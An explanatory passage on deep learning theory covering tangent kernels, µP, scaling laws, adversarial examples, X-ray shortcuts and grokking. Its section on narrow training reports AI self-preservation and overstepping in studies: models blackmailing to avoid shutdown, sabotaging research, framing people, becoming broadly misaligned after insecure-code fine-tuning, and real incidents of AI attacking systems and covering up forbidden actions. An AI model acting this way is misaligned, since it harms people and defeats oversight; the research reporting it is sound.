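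Once the kernel is fixed, theorists can calculate the whole course of training. The errors on the training examples split into patterns, each with its own strength λ in the kernel, and every step multiplies a pattern's error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 has almost vanished after 100 steps, while one with λ = 0.01 still has about 90% of its error. Theorists have also used this approach to prove that training converges and, as LawrenceC notes, to derive non-trivial generalisation bounds.

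Ordinary networks don't learn like this. Their hidden units learn new features during training, whereas the tangent kernel's features never change. The regression with 1,000 equal features and 100 examples shows how much fixed features can increase error. Its excess error was 0.93, because the minimum-norm solution spreads its weights over all the features whether they matter or not. If only five features mattered and a learner could identify them, ordinary regression on those five would have an excess error of about 0.013. LawrenceC reports that networks of ordinary width have outperformed their own tangent kernels.

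### Limits in which features change

The kernel stays fixed because the output is divided by the square root of the width. Dividing the output of the same network by 10,000 instead of 100 gives each weight a hundredth of its previous effect. Each weight then has to move by 0.5 to raise the output by 1, which requires a larger learning rate. Units whose two weights started with the same sign were already raising the output, and both their weights grow in size from 1 to 1.5. In the other units, both weights shrink to 0.5. The output therefore depends more on the units that were raising it from the start. In a network with many inputs, changes of this size can make a unit respond to entirely different inputs.

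These figures are almost the same for a hundred thousand units or a million, so there is still a simple limit to study. Theorists describe this limit by the distribution of weights across units (here half at 1.5 and half at 0.5) without following any single unit. They call this mean-field theory, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions between many objects with an average. Four groups developed it around 2018, but for several years it covered only networks with one hidden layer.

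Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs* papers extended the approach to deep networks and showed that the tangent kernel and the mean-field limit belong to one family. They also produced a result that helps engineers choose the learning rate and other settings before training. The best settings for a small network are often wrong for a large one, and trying many settings on the large network costs too much.

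The best learning rate changes with width, and the reason is easiest to see with Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose a hidden unit has 256 inputs with values around 1, and the learning rate is 0.001. If all the weight changes push the unit's sum the same way, one step moves it by 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. With 4,096 inputs, the same step moves it by 4.1, enough to overwhelm what the unit was computing. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to about 0.26. Yang's rules, known as maximal-update parametrisation or µP, make corrections of this kind for every layer, so a developer can look for good settings on a narrow network and use them on a wide one. Later work extended the method to depth.

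### Scaling laws

Other researchers started with measurements of loss and looked for a formula that fitted them. A language model's loss on a text, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

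Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more weights, more training text or more computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential version of the law for language models in 2020. In a common form,

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computing and *E* is the loss that would remain however much of it the developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and α come from fitting the curve to test runs. Suppose that *E* is 1.7, *A* is 1.3 and α is 0.15, and measure computing in multiples of the smallest run:

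| Computing | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – |
| 10 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 0.13 |

The first three runs are enough to predict the other two. The second fall in loss is 0.71 times the first, so the third should be 0.71 × 0.27 = 0.19. The table also shows that halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes about 100 times as much computing. According to the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws*, developers rely on such curves when they commit a year of a computing cluster's time to one model.

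The law describes performance on new text, so it predicts generalisation, and much more precisely than any of the bounds. But it is a curve fitted to data, and it doesn't explain why loss should follow a power law or why α has the value it has. It also doesn't show which abilities come with a given loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss in OpenAI's models.

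A fitted law also applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data. Better data had made the same amount of computing 12 times as effective, and better methods 3.7 times. A law fitted to the 2019 recipe would therefore have underestimated the performance of models trained with the 2025 one.

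### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as part of a proposal that developers use loss to set common limits on progress. He writes that most AI techniques are ways of harnessing a "much simpler and less interpretable process", the training of a network to predict a very large body of data.

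The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. Extending the old line to November 2026 would have given a loss about 0.1 too high, an error larger than the whole improvement of the previous three years.

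This doesn't necessarily mean that scaling laws have failed. If computing had grown tenfold every year with the same recipe, the yearly falls would have shrunk, as they do in the table. A speed-up therefore needs some other cause, such as a sudden jump in computing or a better recipe. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The models' scores fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If gw is right, the slow years were the exception, and a law relating loss to computing could have held throughout.

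OpenAI's chart can't settle the matter, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the amount of computing. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and without a correction some of the early progress would not show, making the later speed-up look larger than it was.

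Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models with public weights, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best such models overall. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's falling loss curve in December. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

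OpenAI's losses now show a break in trend that broad capability indices do not. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesised that this is because models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a perfect scaling law for loss would have to be combined with a second theory to predict what users will notice.

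### Is a scientific theory emerging?

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that work of this kind is becoming a real theory, which they call learning mechanics. Three of their five lines of evidence are exactly solvable cases, like the chains of two weights above; limits such as infinite width; and simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws and the "edge of stability". On a curve with curvature *s*, gradient descent overshoots further at every step once *s* exceeds 2/η. In many experiments, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches about that value, then hovers there. With a learning rate η of 0.01, that value is 200.

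Their fourth line is progress in separating the effects of settings such as the learning rate, with µP as the main success. The fifth is that different networks trained on different tasks often develop similar preferences and internal representations, which suggests there is something general to explain.

Simon and colleagues call the obstacle complexity, not opacity, because the parts of training are open to inspection but interact in too many ways at once. The data are particularly difficult, since researchers can inspect every training example and still have no simple description of what the examples have in common. The paper lists ten open directions, ranging from predicting scaling laws to eliminating the settings that developers now have to tune. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. They accept this in exchange for a simple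 account of realistic networks, whereas a worst-case bound has to cover the exceptions too.

LawrenceC was unconvinced at first. In *Quick Paper Review* (2026) he wrote that the field had mostly explained phenomena people already knew about, and that engineers who train language models had told him they had no use for it. µP was the exception, but a simple toy model or trial and error can lead to the same rules. His larger complaint was that learning mechanics describes overall statistics of training and doesn't try, as mechanistic interpretability does, to find out what algorithm a particular network has learned. So even if it succeeded completely, he argued, it would fall short of the theory in the paper's title.

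One reader replied that the failure of such sophisticated mathematics to explain language models suggested that the missing explanation lies in the data. LawrenceC answered that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that the task matters. He added that the learner must matter as well, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data.

A few days later he partly changed his mind. He had thought of µP as one brilliant person's achievement, but when he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals pass through wide random networks. µP was therefore part of a research tradition that had built up results over years and made predictions that held up in practice. He now recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers.

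He did not withdraw his doubts about generalisation. In his view, nothing in the mean-field work addresses the puzzles that Zhang and colleagues and Nagarajan and Kolter raised. The random-label test confirms this for µP. µP's rules depend on the shape of the network and not on the labels, so they are the same for a network that learns to recognise dogs and one that memorises noise.

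## Since 2013: where trained networks fail

A generalisation bound or a good test score applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. Networks in use also receive X-rays from other hospitals, requests that nobody anticipated and pictures that someone has altered to mislead them. A network can do very well on its test set and fail badly on all of these.

### Many tiny changes

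In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image networks give wrong answers by changing pictures so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The best-known one comes from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy. A network recognises a photograph of a panda, but classifies it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a faint pattern is added.

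Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with an argument about weighted sums. Suppose a single unit adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, each between 0 and 1, using weights of +0.1 or −0.1. It outputs "dog" if the sum is above 0 and "cat" otherwise, and a certain picture of a dog scores 2. Now suppose the numbers with positive weights fall by 0.01 and those with negative weights rise by 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Each change reduces the sum by only 0.001, but together they reduce it by about 3.07, so the score falls to −1.07 and the unit outputs "cat".

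Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the sum by only about 0.001 × √3,072, or 0.06. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose. In general, if every input may change by up to ε,

largest change in the sum = ε × (sum of the sizes of all the weights).

The alarm unit from the first section has three inputs, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, so changing each input by 0.01 can move its sum by at most 0.04. Pictures have thousands of inputs, so equally small changes can add up to a much larger shift. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a single weighted sum, behaves enough like one when its inputs change only slightly for the effects to add up in the same way.

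This explains how an invisible change can have a large effect, but not why trained weights respond to such faint patterns, or why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another trained on different data.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint patterns are real. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. A feature here is a number calculated from the picture, *f*(*x*), scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, they define

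usefulness = average of *y* × *f*(*x*)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) over all allowed changes δ.

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.5. If the allowed changes can lower the first one's usefulness by at most 0.1, it is still 0.4 in the worst case. If they can lower the second one's by 1, it can fall to −0.5, and the feature then points to the wrong answer. Ordinary training treats the two alike because they are equally useful on unaltered pictures.

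To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random category for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that category, then gave it the new label. To a person, the new labels look much like the random ones Zhang and colleagues used, from which networks learned nothing useful for new pictures. But a new network trained on the altered pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

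A little visible information might have leaked into the new labels, so a second version used a fixed rule, for example labelling every dog "cat". A dog's visible shape then predicts "cat" throughout training, so a network that relied on it would get ordinary dogs wrong. A network trained on this version still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories, the score was 87.9% with the first set of labels and 64.4% with the second.

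The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Separately trained networks can learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, so a change that disturbs those patterns can fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

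Fragile patterns don't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that the fragile patterns are much less useful when networks learn without labels. The patterns may therefore be partly a product of training networks to sort pictures into categories.

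If networks do rely on these patterns, their decisions are harder to explain. A saliency map that highlights a dog's ears may make sense to a person but leave out much of what determined the answer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such networks can't be both meaningful to people and faithful.

### The state of defences

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer replaces the training pictures with altered versions that are especially hard for the current network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests such defences with a standard set of four attacks. The table gives averages for three of its four tests. The last column compares the defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design on unaltered pictures.

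| Pictures | Largest change to each colour value (out of 255) | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack | Accuracy lost by defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network gets 93.6% of the dataset's small, simple pictures right when they are unaltered and 75.3% when an attacker alters them, so the attack roughly quadruples its error rate. The networks date from 2018 to 2024. The losses in the last column are approximate, since Bunzel found an exact match for only about half of the networks. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14 points.

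Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict some loss of accuracy, because a network that ignores fragile patterns gives up real information. They also describe artificial problems for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore isn't inevitable for every dataset.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

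Networks also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcuts" for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. A network might recognise cows by the grass around them and so miss a cow on a beach.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a medical example in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and used those from Indiana University only for testing.

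| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals' X-rays together than on either set alone because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In the pooled data, about 91% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones came from the NIH. AUC measures how often the network scores a random positive X-ray above a random negative one. In about 73% of such pairs, the positive X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from the NIH, so giving Mount Sinai X-rays the higher score ranks the pair correctly. In another 25% or so, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and random guessing ranks half of those pairs correctly. A rule that uses only the hospital therefore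 has an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It used clues such as the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Developers normally rely on tests with new X-rays from the training hospitals, which would have favoured the network that did worse in Indiana.

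The outside figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. Networks trained only at Mount Sinai or only at the NIH had somewhat lower AUCs in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Still, using a network only at the hospital where it was trained doesn't remove the risk. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). This pattern is real in the records, like the lower risk for asthma patients, but it isn't a basis for a diagnosis.

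*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays, which were accurate for sources they had trained on and poor for others. Conditions also change over time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

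### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the pneumonia study, using a shortcut improved the test score. In other cases, networks do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such networks.

In the alarm example, "A and (B or C)" and "A and B" both fit the six training cases from the first section. If the test set contains only those six cases, both rules score 100%. But in a building where the heat sensor, B, is broken, the first rule still gives an alert when there is smoke and carbon monoxide, while the second never gives one.

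D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The copies were almost equally accurate on the usual test set, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions of the pictures. They found similar differences in medical networks. For example, copies of a network that examines photographs of the eye varied more in accuracy when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

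A developer who picks the copy with the best test score therefore leaves its behaviour on pixelated pictures largely to chance. A preference for flat minima or simple functions might explain why all 50 copies do well on ordinary pictures, but it doesn't determine how they handle other kinds. Developers can find that out only by testing for particular conditions, which they have to think of first.

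### Narrow training with broad effects

For language models, it can be hard even to say which new situations resemble the training data. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

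In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same code but showed almost no misalignment elsewhere, so the flawed code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests", and training partly produced the second, broader behaviour.

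Developers would like good behaviour to spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this with Anthropic's Claude models. They tested the models with fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The table shows the effect of further training.

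| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude also giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation close to the test. The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much data of the first kind, although the user had the dilemma and Claude only gave an opinion. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the final step, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

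Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the test results but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. A good test result is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if developers trained it on something close to that test.

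Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. Training a model on documents showing misaligned AI made it behave worse in closely related situations, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so either result could be specific to its set-up. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their documents work.

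Part of the difficulty is that fine-tuning examples don't fully determine what a model learns, as in D'Amour's experiments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models adopted different values depending on documents they had trained on earlier. Someone who read only the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted which values each model would adopt.

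Removing bad examples from training data can also fail. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived scenario and confusion about the date. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another "teacher" model. For some small sets of prompts, switching to a different teacher's answers removed these two behaviours, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which properties of the remaining data pass on these behaviours.

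In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* from the end of 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents outside such fictional tests, in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Researchers couldn't tell from the training examples how far the effects of alignment training would reach, just as they couldn't with Betley's model, which changed far more than its examples suggested.

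### Failing without stopping

Expert systems were brittle too, but they tended to fail in traceable ways. If no rule applied, the program prompted the user or reached no conclusion. If it applied a rule in the wrong situation, such as the tetracycline rule for a child with a fatal infection, users could find that rule in the trace. The trace was not a complete safeguard, since MYCIN could not recognise a disease outside its list.

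A typical image classifier has no point at which it runs out of rules. It calculates a score for each category and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

share of category *i* = e^(score *i*) / (sum of e^(score) over all categories).

If a classifier gives three categories scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first gets about 98%. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. The percentages always add up to 100%, even when a picture matches none of the categories. A classifier of cats, dogs and horses can therefore give a confident answer for a photograph of a bicycle.

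Developers can add a check for unusual inputs, or train a language model to admit that it doesn't know. Both help, but they can also fail in unfamiliar situations. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

Repairs to a network are also less certain to work. A specialist who disagreed with MYCIN's Rule 027 could delete it, and the program would never apply it again, whatever else changed. Cropping the metal tokens out of the X-rays would probably not have stopped a network recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

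## 2022 and 2023: a small network whose late generalisation was explained

Nobody knows in detail what the large networks in these examples compute, or why training led them to compute it. Researchers have mostly worked out both for one very small network, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. During training, it began to get new sums right only long after it had memorised the sums in its training set.

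### A very late improvement

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in missing entries in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 on reaching a fixed value, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, and nine hours after 5 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The networks received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

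The best-known run trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half the table for division modulo 97. The network had about 400,000 weights and got nearly all its training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it did barely better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on those entries rose until about step 100,000 and then fell, so a developer watching the test loss would probably have stopped the run before the fall began and concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking.

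The networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. On a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical training time by 40–50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table would take five to eight times as long as one trained on 30%. For one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

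### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800. The network turns each number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. A component called attention combines the two embeddings, 512 hidden units process the result, and the last weights give each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

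Nanda and colleagues found that a few regular waves account for nearly all of the variation in the embeddings across the numbers 0 to 112. A sine and a cosine wave together give a position on a circle, so the embeddings arrange the numbers around several circles. The network then adds two numbers by adding their angles.

A clock with 12 numbers shows how this works. Put each number *a* at an angle of 30° × *a* and store the cosine and sine of that angle. The number 9 is at 270°, stored as (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, stored as (−0.87, 0.5). Two school formulas give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

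- cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is where 2 sits on the clock. To read off the answer, give each candidate *c* the score

0.5 × cos(30° × *c*) + 0.87 × sin(30° × *c*),

which equals cos(30° × (9 + 5 − *c*)) and is highest when *c* is 2. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score almost as well, though. A second circle, on which each number is 150° further round than the last, separates them:

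| Candidate answer | Score, 30° circle | Score, 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the next best grows from 0.13 to 1.

The real network relies on five circles, with steps of *k* × 360°/113 for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these its key frequencies. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, when the right answer scores 1. On the second, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. In full,

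score for *c* ≈ Σ αₖ × cos(360° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where αₖ is the strength of each circle. The formulas for adding angles require multiplication, which a plain weighted sum can't do. Attention can, because it multiplies some values computed from the input by others. Two of the network's four attention heads, which work in parallel, supply some of these products, and the hidden units complete the calculation.

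### Removing the waves

Nanda and colleagues changed the network to test whether the waves in its weights helped produce the answers or were only a by-product. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that pass from the hidden units to the scores, a sine and a cosine for each circle, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

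They could also describe individual hidden units. Of the 512 units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the outputs of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

This is stronger evidence than the fidelity scores of the 1990s, which measured only whether extracted rules gave the same answers as the network. The researchers could remove a proposed step and see whether the network still worked. Their formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the loss, so the remaining 5% was not helping the network.

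### Three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network worked, they could look for the same mechanism in earlier versions from training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump in performance. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, and it falls as the general method develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network starts to rely on the general method even for sums it has memorised.

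| Phase | Passes through the training data | Loss on new sums | What changes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | the network fits its training sums without the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | falls suddenly | weight decay removes the memorised answers |

A "circuit" here is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. The training and test losses hardly changed for 8,000 passes while the circuit for addition grew.

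A circuit that grows gradually can produce a sudden jump in accuracy because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose that, on a new sum, the circuit gives the right answer a lead of *g*, while weights left over from memorisation raise some wrong answer by *m*. The network answers wrongly until *g* exceeds *m*. If that happens at about the same time for most sums, accuracy rises sharply even though neither *g* nor *m* has jumped. Consistent with this, networks stripped of everything but the key frequencies did well on new sums earlier in training than the complete network did. The clean-up of the leftover weights was fast, however, since the overall size of the weights also dropped sharply during it.

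Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. They could not calculate restricted loss in advance, because that requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Four other runs from different random starts settled on different sets of three or four frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network.

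### Why memorisation gives way

Both solutions fit the training sums, but the circuit does it with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. This advantage grows with the amount of data, because memorising more sums takes more weight and the circuit needs no more. With a modulus of 53, 30% of the table is about 840 sums, and the networks generalised only when Nanda and colleagues made weight decay five times as strong. With a modulus of 401, the same share is about 48,000 sums, and the networks generalised straight away.

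Varma and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 and used it to predict two new effects, which they then observed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", accuracy on new examples rises late but only partly. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) explains that their account implies a critical amount of data below which networks memorise.

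This network learned a solution that generalises because its training explicitly favoured small weights, and addition happens to have a general solution that needs smaller weights than a long list of answers. This is a case of the simplicity bias described earlier in which we can identify both the preference and why it suits the task.

Networks can also generalise late without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) cites work by Gromov in which networks grokked modular arithmetic without any regularisation. Too much weight decay can prevent generalisation, according to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026). In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the size of the starting weights to produce grokking on images, language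 and molecules and to eliminate it on arithmetic. The delay therefore depends partly on how researchers set up the training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) still treats the length of the delay as a question to explain, even in a much simpler model.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training finds circles in networks with one hidden layer. A unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. All of them grow during training, but each grows faster as it gets stronger, so the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights soon dominates. Each unit then gives a noisy signal for the answer, and most of the noise cancels when there are many units. In the paper's idealised network, this leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks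 half as high, at twice each input. For 3 + 5, the false peaks would be at 6 and 10.

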